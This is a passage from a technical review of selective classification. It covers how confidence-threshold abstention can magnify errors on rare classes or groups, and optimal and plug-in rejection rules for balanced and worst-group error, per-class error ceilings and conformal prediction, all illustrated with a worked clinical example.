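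With a larger budget of 100 deferrals, the specialist also sees region B and corrects its 20 tail errors. But the ten tail cases in region A are deferred last, and until then the classifier mislabels every tail case it accepts. The specialist would have to examine 90 cases to find each of the ten.

The confidence scores in this example need no recalibration. Rabanser and Papernot divide the shortfall between a selective classifier and a perfect ordering of its answers into several parts. One is ranking error, which occurs when the classifier accepts cases it is less likely to get right than some it defers. The example has no ranking error, and the whole shortfall comes from the overlap between the two diseases. They also conclude that, for real networks, calibration methods that preserve the order of the scores do little to improve selective classification.

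### When abstention lowers a group's accuracy

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, work out in general when abstention helps or harms a group. Their analysis uses the margin. For two classes, they rescale the softmax confidence p to ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The margin is this number when the prediction is right and its negative when the prediction is wrong.

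A threshold τ on the rescaled confidence removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. Accepted correct cases lie to the right of that band and accepted errors to the left. If F(m) is the share of a group with a margin of m or less, the group's accuracy on accepted cases is

(1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

In the three-region example, 20 tail cases have a margin of 0.35, another 20 have −0.46 and the last 10 have −2.24. Once τ passes 0.35, the model defers every tail case it classified correctly.

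Smoother distributions can behave the same way. Suppose a group's margins follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If the mean is 1, accuracy rises from 84% at full coverage to 96% on the cases accepted at τ = 1. If the mean is −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% at full coverage to 32% on the cases accepted at τ = 1 and 23% at τ = 2.

Raising the threshold τ changes accuracy because the two tails of the distribution shrink at different rates. The share of the group that is accepted and wrong is F(−τ). If the distribution is symmetric around its mean μ, the share that is accepted and right is F(2μ − τ). Raising τ moves both points left by the same amount, and in a normal distribution F shrinks proportionally faster further to the left. When μ is negative, 2μ − τ is further left than −τ, so correct answers disappear faster than errors and accuracy falls. The reverse happens when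 μ is positive.

Jones and colleagues prove this for symmetric distributions in which the logarithm of F is concave below the mean. These include normal and uniform distributions and symmetric mixtures of two normal distributions. For all of them, abstention steadily raises a group's accuracy if it is above 50% at full coverage and steadily lowers it if it is below 50%. A skew towards correct answers preserves a rising accuracy curve, and a skew towards errors preserves a falling one. The theorem does not cover a group that starts above 50% but has a long tail of confident errors.

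Abstention can also improve a group's accuracy while widening its gap with other groups. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare each selective classifier with a group-agnostic reference, which accepts the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers but picks them at random. In the three-region example with region C deferred, the reference would have a tail error of about 53% on accepted cases, compared with 100% for the threshold.

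Matching the reference is hard when the groups' error rates at full coverage are far apart. Suppose the worst group has an error of 30% at full coverage and the other cases have an error of 5%. For the worst group to do at least as well as under the reference at every threshold, the classifier must at first abstain on a share of that group at least six times as large as the share of the other cases, because its error rate is six times theirs. If the two margin distributions have the same log-concave shape and differ only in position, the worst group does no better than under the reference at any threshold.

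### The experiments

Jones and colleagues tested standard networks on five datasets where earlier work had found that models rely on a misleading cue. They grouped the examples by each combination of label and cue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair is correlated with being female, and blond men make up only 1,387 of 162,770 training images.

| Dataset | Label to predict | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
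|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | falls |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | mixed |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung | a support device in the X-ray | mixed |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of Christianity | mixed |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | negation words | rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%, it fell further, consistent with the theorem. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst. Abstention therefore cut the worst group's error rate by less than a third and the second-worst group's by about four fifths. On every dataset, the worst group did substantially worse than under the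 group-agnostic reference. Results were similar when confidence was measured instead by how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network trained on the X-ray dataset can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It tends to do worst on patients with fluid but no device, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed yet.

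Jones and colleagues then trained networks with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the training loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. The groups had similar accuracies before abstention, and abstention improved the worst group at a rate close to the reference, with small gaps on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs group labels for the training data. In two MultiNLI groups, accuracy still dropped at very low coverage, but 17 of the 20 most confident examples they inspected there were mislabelled. Some of the confident mistakes in a small group may therefore be labelling errors in the dataset.

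### From misleading cues to rare classes

The groups in these experiments are not classes. Blond men are rare, but blond hair and men are each common enough in the training set, and the network fails because it has learned a shortcut. The margin argument still applies to tail classes, because it uses only the distribution of margins within a group, and a class is a group. Tail classes are also likely to have accuracy below the 50% line, and the rarest CIFAR-100-LT classes stayed well below it even after logit adjustment. On ImageNet-LT, too, Narasimhan and colleagues found that Chow's rule worked much better for head classes than for tail classes.

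The hope of removing the conflict by learning better features may not carry over. For regression, where the target is a number, *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves that every group's error falls as coverage falls if the features are "sufficient", meaning that group membership adds no information about the target once the features are known. A network that recognises the bird itself could meet this condition on Waterbirds, since the background would then add no information about the type of bird.

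When the groups are the classes, group membership is the label to be predicted. Knowing it adds information unless the features already determine the class with certainty. In the three-region example they do not, and no training method can change that, though better images or further tests might. With a misleading cue, by contrast, the information is usually in the image, but the network has failed to use it.

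### Later evidence

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) returned to Waterbirds in *The Margin Knows the Background*. Without further training, they tested three pretrained models that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. One set of descriptions named only "waterbird" and "landbird". The other named 200 species, and the researchers combined the species scores into scores for the two classes. They used the gap between the two class scores as the abstention score, which ranks images exactly as softmax confidence does when there are only two classes. The table gives the error on accepted images as the target coverage falls from 90% to 70%.

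| Model | Descriptions | Worst-group error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | two classes | 57.2% → 60.8% | 27.9% → 24.6% |
| LAION CLIP | two classes | 73.0% → 78.6% | 37.2% → 34.7% |
| SigLIP | two classes | 51.2% → 52.7% | 14.6% → 10.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 200 species | 30.6% → 24.0% | 12.6% → 6.9% |
| LAION CLIP | 200 species | 30.0% → 21.4% | 10.0% → 5.0% |
| SigLIP | 200 species | 6.7% → 3.5% | 2.8% → 0.7% |

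Worst-group error rose in the three rows where it started above 50% and fell in the three where it started below. Jones and colleagues' theorem predicts this pattern, although the six rows share one set of test images and the SigLIP increase is small. On a second dataset, NICO++, which has 60 kinds of object in six settings, the worst setting's error fell along with the overall error.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried the largest logit as the score. On Waterbirds with species descriptions and a target coverage of 80%, the least-covered group trailed overall coverage by 13 to 22 points under the usual score and by 4 to 6 points under the largest logit, but overall error rose by about two points. On NICO++, the same change raised error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, so the largest logit is not a general remedy.

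A threshold can also treat groups unequally even when the error on accepted cases is low for every group. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent 1,000 requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial classifiers and accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.9. When a classifier answered a request correctly in both English and another language, the English answer was more likely to meet the threshold, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. The error on accepted requests was no higher than 8.2% in any language. OpenAI's classifier gave the right answer but fell short of the threshold on 32% of all Swahili requests, compared with 22% of English ones. Its calibration error was nearly the same in every language, so a calibration check would not have revealed the difference.

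These needless deferrals resemble the 20 correct tail labels in region C. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) argues that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups because small samples justify less confidence. Under the standard Bayesian estimate it uses, three matching outcomes out of three give a probability of 80%, while 100 out of 100 give 99%. Neural networks do not reliably lower their confidence for small groups, as their overconfidence on long-tailed data shows. Still, a model can abstain often on a group and also have a high error rate on the cases it accepts from that group. In the three-region example, the model defers 40% of tail cases and 1% of head cases, and it misclassifies every tail case it accepts.

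Not every study finds that disparities grow. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, abstention clearly lowered the error rate, but its effect on two measures of fairness between groups was erratic, much like the effect of abstaining at random. This is consistent with the margin argument, which predicts harm only for particular margin distributions, so the effect has to be measured on each dataset. A threshold that works well for every group at first may also stop doing so. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a single threshold to limit a language model's average error. After a moderate shift in the mix of groups, the error for individual groups exceeded that limit in 47% of resampled trials.

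### The case for Chow's rule

Chow's rule worked as intended in the three-region example. Deferring the 30 cases in region C corrected ten errors, while deferring 30 cases from region B would have corrected 8.6 on average. No other choice of 30 cases can be expected to correct more than ten, because the label is wrong in a third of the cases in region C and in a smaller share everywhere else.

The same holds for any budget, and Franc and colleagues prove that it holds for any fixed classifier, even a poor one. The rule still minimizes total errors when the expert makes mistakes, as long as the expert's error rate is the same for every kind of case. Deferring region B instead therefore reduces errors on the rare disease but increases the total.

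Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are the true ones, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimates. That seems too strong in general, since every practical system uses estimates and many work well, but the warning applies most strongly to tail classes.

The other premise is that all errors are equally bad, and the result is very sensitive to it. Franc and colleagues' proof allows any loss, so a missed tail case can be given weight w and a mislabelled head case weight 1. With the labels unchanged, the expected loss per case is 20w/70 in region B and 10/30 in region C, so region B should go first if w exceeds 7/6, or about 1.17. A clinic that considers a missed case of the rare disease at least 20% worse than the opposite mistake should therefore defer region B first. This follows from Chow's own reasoning, with expected loss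 in place of the probability of error.

Region A, by contrast, has an expected loss per case of only w/90, so its cases should go to the specialist before region C's only if w exceeds 30. At ordinary weights, it makes sense to leave those ten tail cases with the classifier, because finding them would take up most of the specialist's time. The remedy for region A is better information, such as a further test that separates the two diseases. A second check that does not depend on confidence can serve the same purpose. For instance, Lenders and colleagues built a classifier that can withhold even a confident prediction when similar people from a more favoured demographic group received better outcomes.

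### How much each error should count

Weighting every case equally is right when mistakes are about equally bad whatever the true class. Chow's early work dealt with character recognition, where misreading a rare letter in a typed document is usually no worse than misreading a common one. A company that pays a clerk the same amount to correct each wrong label should also minimise the number of errors, because giving rare classes extra weight would make it spend more on corrections.

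Weighting all errors equally is wrong when the rare class is the reason for using the system. A clinic screens skin lesions mainly to find the few cancers, and a missed melanoma can be fatal, while a false alarm may lead to one unnecessary biopsy. Equal weighting is also questionable when the classes represent groups of people who are equally entitled to good service. Users who write in a less common language gain little from a low average error if most of the accepted answers go to English speakers.

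Balanced error replaces one assumption about costs with another. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that ordinary error and balanced error are both special cases of expected cost. Ordinary error gives every mistake the same cost, while balanced error sets the cost at the inverse of the class's frequency. In the three-region example, one tail error would count as much as 19 head errors. *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems* (2014) points out that this cost grows without limit as a class becomes rarer. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, missing a case would count as much as 9,999 false alarms, regardless of how serious the disease is.

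A clinic can avoid both defaults by judging how serious each kind of mistake is separately from estimating how common each class will be where the system is used. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the same separation in its classification of metrics. The first task requires medical judgement, and the second requires data about the clinic's patients. Class frequencies in the training data are a poor guide to either. For example, a conservation agency can't infer from the number of iNaturalist photographs of a species how many of the animals there are or how serious it would be to overlook one.

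## Rejection rules that give rare classes equal weight

Chow's reasoning still holds when each kind of error has a fixed weight, but not for balanced error with abstention, because the weight of an error then depends on the rejection rule. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule for this case and a way to approximate it with a network that is already trained.

### The balanced risk

Divide the classes into K groups, such as head and tail, and let e_k be the error rate among the accepted cases of group k. The balanced risk is

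(1/K) × (e_1 + … + e_K) + c × P(abstain).

It averages the error rates of the groups and adds a penalty c for each abstention. Each error rate is itself a fraction:

e_k = P(wrong, accepted, group k) / P(accepted, group k).

Without abstention, the denominators are the groups' fixed shares of the population. Abstention shrinks them, so deferring region C in the three-region example makes every remaining tail error count for more, including the errors in region A, even though region A itself has not changed.

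Chow's rule puts a threshold on the largest posterior probability. Narasimhan and colleagues show that this is still the best form of rule for minimising ordinary error on accepted cases, though the threshold has a different value. Each abstention shrinks the denominator of that error, but the same denominator applies to every case, so all errors are rescaled alike. With several groups, each group's error has its own denominator, so each abstention changes how much errors in one group count relative to errors in another.

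### The optimal rule

The denominators depend on which inputs the system accepts, so the derivation gives each group a number α_k and requires it to equal K times the fraction of all inputs that belong to that group and are accepted. Fixing the α values makes the denominators constant and leaves a standard optimisation problem with one constraint per group. Each constraint has a multiplier μ_k, which weights that group's accepted share in the Lagrangian.

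Write g(y) for the group that contains class y. The optimal classifier predicts the class with the highest value of

P(y | x) / α_g(y),

and the optimal rejection rule abstains when

max_y P(y | x)/α_g(y) < Σ_y [1/α_g(y) − μ_g(y)] × P(y | x) − c.

The theorem assumes that the posterior probabilities vary continuously and that the optimal rule accepts at least some minimum share of every group.

Dividing by α favours groups from which the system accepts few cases. If the system never abstains, α_k is K times the group's share of the population, and the labels are those of logit adjustment applied to groups. The rejection rule is easier to read after moving some terms across. The system abstains when

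Σ_{y ≠ h(x)} P(y | x)/α_g(y) > c + Σ_y μ_g(y) × P(y | x).

The left side is the chance that the label is wrong, with a larger weight for possible errors on small groups. The right side is the threshold, which varies with the input because it averages the multipliers according to how likely each group is for that input. If every α were 1 and every μ were 0, the rule would be Chow's.

We can derive the multipliers from the effect of abstaining on one more case. Abstaining removes that case's chance of error from the numerator of its group's error rate, which lowers the rate. It also shrinks the denominator, which raises the rate in proportion to its current value. Balancing the two effects gives μ_k = e_k/α_k at the optimum. Abstaining on a case therefore lowers a group's error rate only if the case is more likely to be misclassified than the group's average accepted case.

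When there are only two classes and each is its own group, the rule's varying threshold reduces to one constant threshold for each predicted class.

### The three regions again

In the three-region example, predicting tail instead of head in region B lowers balanced error from 30.5% to 13.2% without any abstention. The region's 50 head cases become errors, which raises head error from 1.1% to 6.3%, but its 20 tail cases become correct, which lowers tail error from 60% to 20%.

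The table shows balanced error on accepted cases when the system also defers 30 cases. When it defers only part of a region, it picks those cases at random.

| Label for region B | No deferral | Defer region C | Defer 30 from B | Defer 30 from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head | 30.5% | 50.0% | 26.4% | 30.4% |
| tail | 13.2% | 19.3% | 14.1% | 13.0% |

With the original labels, abstaining in region C, as Chow's rule does, raises balanced error to 50% because every accepted tail case is then wrong. With these labels, region B is the best place to abstain. After relabelling, region A is best and abstaining in region B does harm. Keeping the original labels and optimising only the rejections would give a balanced error of 26.4%, twice that of the best combination, so the labels and rejections have to be chosen together.

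The formulas give the same answer. Before any abstention, α is 1.9 for the head class and 0.1 for the tail class, and the multipliers follow from the error rates of 6.3% and 20%.

| Region | Label | Weighted chance of error | Threshold at c = 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | head | 0.11 | 0.06 | +0.06 |
| B | tail | 0.38 | 0.60 | −0.22 |
| C | tail | 0.18 | 1.34 | −1.17 |

Only region A exceeds its threshold. Region B has the largest weighted chance of error, but deferring it would remove correctly labelled tail cases from a group that has few of them.

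This is an odd way to use a specialist, given how few tail cases region A contains. It happens because balanced error on accepted cases ignores what happens to a case after the system defers it. Suppose the specialist is always right and the clinic counts the final diagnoses of all 1,000 patients. With region B relabelled, deferring 30 cases from region B then gives a balanced error of 12.0%, compared with 12.8% for deferring 30 from region A. Balanced error on accepted cases is suitable for judging the answers a system gives by itself, but a clinic that cares about final diagnoses needs a different objective.

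### Balanced training followed by Chow's rule

A simpler approach is to train the network on a balanced loss, so that its confidence is no longer biased toward head classes, and then apply Chow's rule to that confidence. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the resulting rule differs from the optimal one.

Let π_k be group k's share of the training data. A balanced loss weights each example by 1/π_k, and a network that minimises it outputs the probabilities

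[P(y | x)/π_g(y)] / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y P(y | x)/π_g(y).

Abstaining when the largest of these falls below 1 − c is the same as abstaining when

Σ_{y ≠ h(x)} P(y | x)/π_g(y) > c × Z(x).

This rule computes its weights from the groups' shares before abstention, whereas the optimal rule uses the shares that remain afterwards. It also multiplies the penalty c by Z(x), while the optimal rule adds c to a separate term. Z(x) is large for inputs that probably belong to the tail, about 1.3 in region A and 13.7 in region C, so the same c discourages abstention much more in region C. Other constant weights in the loss would change Z(x), but the rule would still multiply c by it.

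The practical difference can be small. A network with balanced training would have a confidence of 82% in region A, 88% in region B and 97% in region C, so Chow's rule would defer region A first, as the optimal rule does. The two rules are similar because Z(x) and the multiplier term are both weighted sums of the posterior probabilities. The weight for group k is c/π_k in the balanced version of Chow's rule and e_k/α_k in the optimal rule. If the groups have similar error rates, and abstention leaves their proportions roughly unchanged, the two thresholds rise and fall together.

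Group DRO is designed to produce similar error rates across groups. Jones and colleagues had already recommended training this way before applying a confidence threshold, and the argument above suggests that the combination should come fairly close to the optimal rule. But it requires retraining the network, which may be expensive, or impossible if the model was bought from a vendor.

### The plug-in algorithm

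The plug-in method leaves the network alone. It takes the softmax outputs of a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy and puts them in place of P(y | x) in the optimal rule. That leaves 2K unknown numbers, one α and one μ for each group. Searching over all of them quickly becomes infeasible, but α has to match the accepted shares, so the algorithm searches over the multipliers and computes α as it goes:

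1. Choose values for the multipliers and a starting guess for α.
2. Build the classifier and the rejection rule from the formulas.
3. Run them on held-out labelled data, and set each α_k to K times the share of the data that the rule accepts from group k.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times in the experiments.
5. Record the balanced error on accepted held-out cases, then start again with other multipliers. Keep the combination with the lowest error.

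The repetition matters because each rule changes the weights used to derive it. In the three-region example, a first rule that deferred region C would lower α for the tail class from 0.1 to 0.06. A possible tail error would then weigh 16.7 instead of 10, which could change both the labels and the rejections in the next round.

With two groups, the search covers only the difference between the two multipliers. Because the posterior probabilities sum to one, nothing else about the multipliers affects the order in which the system rejects cases. The remaining terms combine with c into one threshold, which the user sets at the percentile that gives the desired rejection rate. The experiments tried only three values for the difference.

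Updating α iteratively is a heuristic, so Narasimhan and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search on CIFAR-100-LT. The exhaustive search lowered average balanced error from 0.282 to 0.264 on the validation data, but only from 0.291 to 0.284 on the test data. The heuristic therefore did nearly as well on the test data, and part of the exhaustive search's gain on the validation data came from overfitting.

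To minimise worst-group error, a second algorithm runs the first one repeatedly with different group weights. In each round, it uses one half of the validation data to find the best rule for the weighted average of the groups' error rates. It then measures each group's error on the other half, multiplies the group's weight by exp(ξ × error), where ξ is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. This shifts weight towards the group with the higher error. For example, if the weights start at 50% each, ξ is 1, the head error is 10% and the tail error is 40%, the tail's weight rises to 57% for the next round.

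This procedure has a guarantee, but it is loose. It bounds how far the risk can exceed the best possible when a system picks at random among the rules from all rounds. The bound includes the term 2√(log K / T), where K is the number of groups and T is the number of rounds. With two groups and the 25 rounds used in the experiments, that term alone is 0.33, or 33 percentage points of error. The experiments also kept only the final rule, to allow a fair comparison with methods that do not randomise, and used a larger step size than the proof does. The case for the algorithm therefore depends on its measured results.

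For measures that are not a weighted average of the groups' error rates, the optimum may be a mixture of up to K + 1 rules, with the system choosing one at random for each input. The same image could then lead to a referral on one day and a diagnosis on the next, which a clinic might struggle to explain to a patient.

### Results on three benchmarks

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-100-LT, ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018. They trained a ResNet-32 on the first and a ResNet-50 on the other two, divided the classes into a head group and a tail group, and averaged the results over five runs. Each cell in the table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) for balanced error, then for worst-group error, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret this area as the expected error when one picks the coverage uniformly at random.

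| Method | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, ordinary training | 0.509 / 0.883 | 0.409 / 0.685 | 0.131 / 0.162 |
| Joint training of classifier and rejection rule | 0.483 / 0.785 | 0.526 / 0.784 | 0.200 / 0.246 |
| Chow's rule, balanced training | 0.359 / 0.570 | 0.213 / 0.274 | 0.111 / 0.114 |
| Chow's rule, group DRO training | 0.325 / 0.333 | 0.197 / 0.211 | 0.110 / 0.117 |
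| Plug-in for balanced error | 0.292 / 0.416 | 0.205 / 0.248 | 0.108 / 0.118 |
| Plug-in for worst-group error | 0.287 / 0.321 | 0.198 / 0.213 | 0.108 / 0.113 |

The joint method uses Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which gives the network an extra output for abstaining. Like Chow's rule, it is designed to minimize ordinary error.

On CIFAR-100-LT with Chow's rule, an average of 88% of the answers given on the worst group are wrong. The worst-group plug-in cuts this to 32% with the same network. Because balanced error is the average of the two groups' errors, we can also calculate the other group's average error, which rises from about 14% to 25% on CIFAR-100-LT and from 13% to 18% on ImageNet-LT. As expected, Chow's rule still has the lowest overall error.

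The comparison with group DRO training is much closer. On CIFAR-100-LT, the plug-in has clearly lower balanced error (0.287 against 0.325), but its lead in worst-group error is within the margin of uncertainty, which is 0.018 for the plug-in. On ImageNet-LT the two methods are practically equal, and on iNaturalist the plug-in is ahead by at most 0.004. The plug-in's main advantage is that it doesn't require retraining. On this evidence, someone who is about to train a network anyway has little reason to prefer it to group DRO with Chow's rule.

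On ImageNet-LT, the plug-in designed for balanced error had a balanced error of 0.205, while the worst-group version reached 0.198. The balanced version therefore missed the optimum. The search over three values may be too coarse, or the network's probabilities may be too inaccurate for the formula to hold exactly. The plug-in still works surprisingly well given how badly calibrated such networks are. Choosing α and μ by measured error, instead of computing them from the network's own probabilities, probably compensates for some of the distortion.

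The results are hard to carry over to other settings, partly because the validation data was balanced. Tuning used a fifth of the balanced CIFAR-100 test set, or 2,000 images, with about 20 from each class and about 600 from the tail. A naturally long-tailed sample of the same size would contain only about 60 tail images, so the estimates of tail error that guide the search would be far noisier.

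Using two groups can also hide failures on single classes. The theorem covers the case where each class has its own group, and Narasimhan and colleagues describe a gradient-based search for problems with many groups. But their experiments don't test how well the search works with hundreds of classes.

### Cheaper methods for balanced error

Castro, da Silva and Silva (2025), in *Efficient Methods for Selective Classification under Balanced Error Rate*, object that the plug-in is slow to tune and sensitive to the choice of search values. They treat each class as its own group and drop the multipliers. They score each case by the negative of its weighted chance of error and accept it if the score is above a single threshold used for all inputs.

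They justify this with a theorem that builds on the result of Franc and colleagues, which covers any fixed loss but not weights that depend on the rejection rule. Under the theorem, a rule is optimal if its weights match the class proportions that an optimal rule would leave among accepted cases, and the rule itself leaves those same proportions. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such weights or guarantee that they exist. They don't exist in the three-region example at 97% coverage, because the optimal rule defers cases from region A, but the score without multipliers is lowest in region B and remains so under any small adjustment to the weights.

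Castro and colleagues propose three methods based on this score:

- The static method uses the original class proportions as weights. It is a good approximation when abstention leaves those proportions roughly unchanged.
- The adaptive method re-estimates the proportions among accepted cases and rebuilds the rule, over and over. It averages each new estimate with the old ones to prevent the weights from oscillating.
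- Filter-by-class keeps the original proportions as weights but sets a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that the system accepts the same fraction of each.

In the three-region example with 30 deferrals, the static and adaptive methods would defer cases from region B and raise balanced error from 13.2% to 14.1%. Filter-by-class would defer 27 cases with a head label, all from region A, and three with a tail label, from region B. Its balanced error would be about 13.1%, close to the optimal 13.0%. Separate thresholds can thus partly compensate for the missing multipliers.

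The first experiments used two overlapping Gaussian classes with known probabilities, one more spread out than the other. When the spread-out class was the rare one, at 10% of cases, all the methods for balanced error beat Chow's rule, and filter-by-class was slightly better than the rest except at very low coverage. When the compact class was the rare one, the methods performed similarly at high coverage, but below 70% the plug-in and the static method got worse until they matched Chow's rule. The adaptive method did best down to 35% coverage. Filter-by-class was the only method that stayed reliable at very low coverage, though it was not the best at high coverage.

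The remaining test used images of lymph node tissue, with nine healthy images for every one that showed a tumour. All the methods for balanced error performed well down to about 80% coverage. Below that, filter-by-class did best, approaching zero error at 5% coverage, while the others got worse. The plug-in method failed at about 30% coverage and the adaptive method at about 10%. The validation set had 2,909 images, about 290 of them with tumours, so at low coverage a method that has to estimate the accepted share of each class must do so from a few dozen tumour images or fewer.

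Tuning the plug-in for one full set of synthetic experiments took 69 minutes, compared with just over three minutes for the adaptive method and almost no time for the other two. For a problem with two classes and a moderate rate of abstention, filter-by-class or the adaptive method seems a sensible first choice. It is unknown whether they scale to the long-tailed benchmarks, because Castro and colleagues tested only two classes and left problems with more classes to future work.

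### Abstaining on most of a rare class

Balanced risk gives rare classes equal weight in errors but not in abstentions. Each abstention adds the same penalty c whatever the class, so abstaining on all 50 tail cases adds no more to the risk than abstaining on 50 of the 950 head cases. A system that abstained on 45 tail cases and labelled the other five correctly would have a tail error of zero, and its average coverage could still be high.

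This happened in the experiments with the compact rare class. The test set had 50,000 cases, about 5,000 of them from the rare class, and Castro and colleagues stopped plotting a method when it accepted fewer than 50 cases from either class. The adaptive method's curve stopped at around 35% overall coverage, where the method accepted less than 1% of the rare class.

Replacing the average with a limit on each class's error does not remove the problem. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, study two classes and minimise the total share of abstentions while keeping the error on accepted cases of each class below a chosen level. The best rule sets two thresholds on the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the input favours one class over the other, and abstains between them. A limit is easier than a weight to discuss with a doctor, and it prevents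 a low error on one class from offsetting a high error on the other, which an average allows. But the total share of abstentions counts each class in proportion to its size, so abstaining on a rare class still adds little to the total.

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) also minimises abstention under a limit for each class, but it calculates the error rate as a share of the whole class instead of the accepted cases. Rava and Gang warn that this kind of limit can mislead, because a rule that rarely labels cases from a class will also make few errors on it. In the class of 50, a rule that labelled only five cases and got them all wrong would have an error rate of 10%.

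A similar disparity appears with AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023) found that existing selective classifiers failed to raise AUC on imbalanced data, and suggested that this happens because the classifiers reject the minority class more often. Their own methods choose which cases to reject in order to raise AUC directly. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) reports that one of these methods raised the AUC of a boosted-tree classifier on Adult, a census dataset, from 0.928 at 99% target coverage to 0.965 at 75%.

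## Separate thresholds and guarantees for each class

A user can set a target for each class and require the system to meet all of them, instead of averaging error rates across classes. The target can be for the error rate, the abstention rate, or how often a list of candidate labels contains the true one.

### An error ceiling for each class

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* studies two classes, 0 and 1. The user sets a maximum error rate for each class, α₀ and α₁, and the learner picks two regions of the input space. Region 0 contains the inputs for which class 0 remains a possible label, and region 1 contains those for which class 1 does. An input in only one region gets that region's label. The system abstains on inputs in the overlap, called the ambiguity region. Inputs in neither region get label 0 by convention.

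The error of a class is the share of its cases that fall outside its own region. The learner then solves

minimise P(x lies in both regions), subject to error of class 0 ≤ α₀ and error of class 1 ≤ α₁.

A classifier that must always answer may be unable to keep both classes' error rates within their limits, because moving its boundary lowers one error rate and raises the other. Enlarging both classes' regions lowers both error rates, but more inputs then fall in both regions.

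In the three-region example, region A holds 890 head and 10 tail cases, region B holds 50 and 20, and region C holds 10 and 20. With both error ceilings at 20%, the system can accept every case by labelling region A head and the other two tail, which again gives error rates of 20% on tail cases and 6.3% on head cases. With both ceilings at 10%, it may miss only five tail cases, so it can no longer label half of region A, or 450 cases, as head. Because the head error rate is still below its ceiling, the system can label 35 of those cases, chosen at random, as tail and so cut abstentions to about 415. No clinic would want those 35 labels, but the objective counts only abstentions and gives no credit for reducing errors further below the ceiling.

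A real learner has only a sample, with n_j cases from class j. The guarantee assumes that these cases are independent draws from the distribution the system will face, and that the family of candidate rules has a finite VC dimension d, a measure of how many different labellings the rules can produce. With high probability, each class's error then exceeds its ceiling by at most a slack of order

√(d log n_j / n_j).

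The share of abstentions exceeds the best possible share by a similar term, computed from the whole sample. With 10,000 head cases and 100 tail cases, the slack is about seven times as large for the tail class, so the guarantee is weakest where it is needed most.

A rule without randomness can't always avoid this slack, because for some distributions every pair of regions that stays strictly below both ceilings abstains far more than necessary. A randomised version removes the slack by sometimes replacing a learned region with the whole input space. If the ceiling is 5% and the slack is another 5%, replacing the region half the time brings the average error back to 5%. The ceiling then holds only on average over the random draw.

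In experiments with error ceilings of 5%, neural networks trained on this objective abstained less than a plug-in method that Lei published in 2014. Abstention fell from 35% to 26% on data from 310 patients with and without spinal disorders, and from 60% to 43% on simulated telescope data. The error rates stayed close to 5%. In both datasets, however, the larger class is only about twice the size of the smaller one.

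In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) cap abstentions instead of errors, with a separate limit for each true class, to keep a system from abstaining on most of a rare class. Their method sets two thresholds on a classifier's score and abstains when the score falls between them. On an abalone dataset with 335 positive and 3,842 negative cases, an earlier method with one overall cap of 10% abstained on 29.7% of the positives and 8.4% of the negatives. With a separate 10% cap for each class, their method abstained on 9.0% and 9.6%. These caps don't limit errors, though, and a system may not be able to meet tight limits on both abstentions and errors.

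### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns the output of any trained classifier into a set of candidate labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. The literature calls this rate coverage. Here it is the inclusion rate, since coverage already means the share of inputs that a system accepts. For an error level α, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly. A common choice is one minus the classifier's probability for that label.
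2. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and compute the score of each case's true label.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%.

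The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the true label. The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be accurate, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

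The system can use these sets as a rejection rule by accepting a case when its set holds exactly one label and abstaining when the set holds several labels or none. The 90% guarantee does not apply to the accepted cases alone. With two classes, a set that holds both labels always contains the true one, so only sets with one label or none can miss it. If 10% of all sets miss the true label and the system accepts half of the cases, up to 20% of its answers are wrong.

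### An average guarantee and a guarantee for each class

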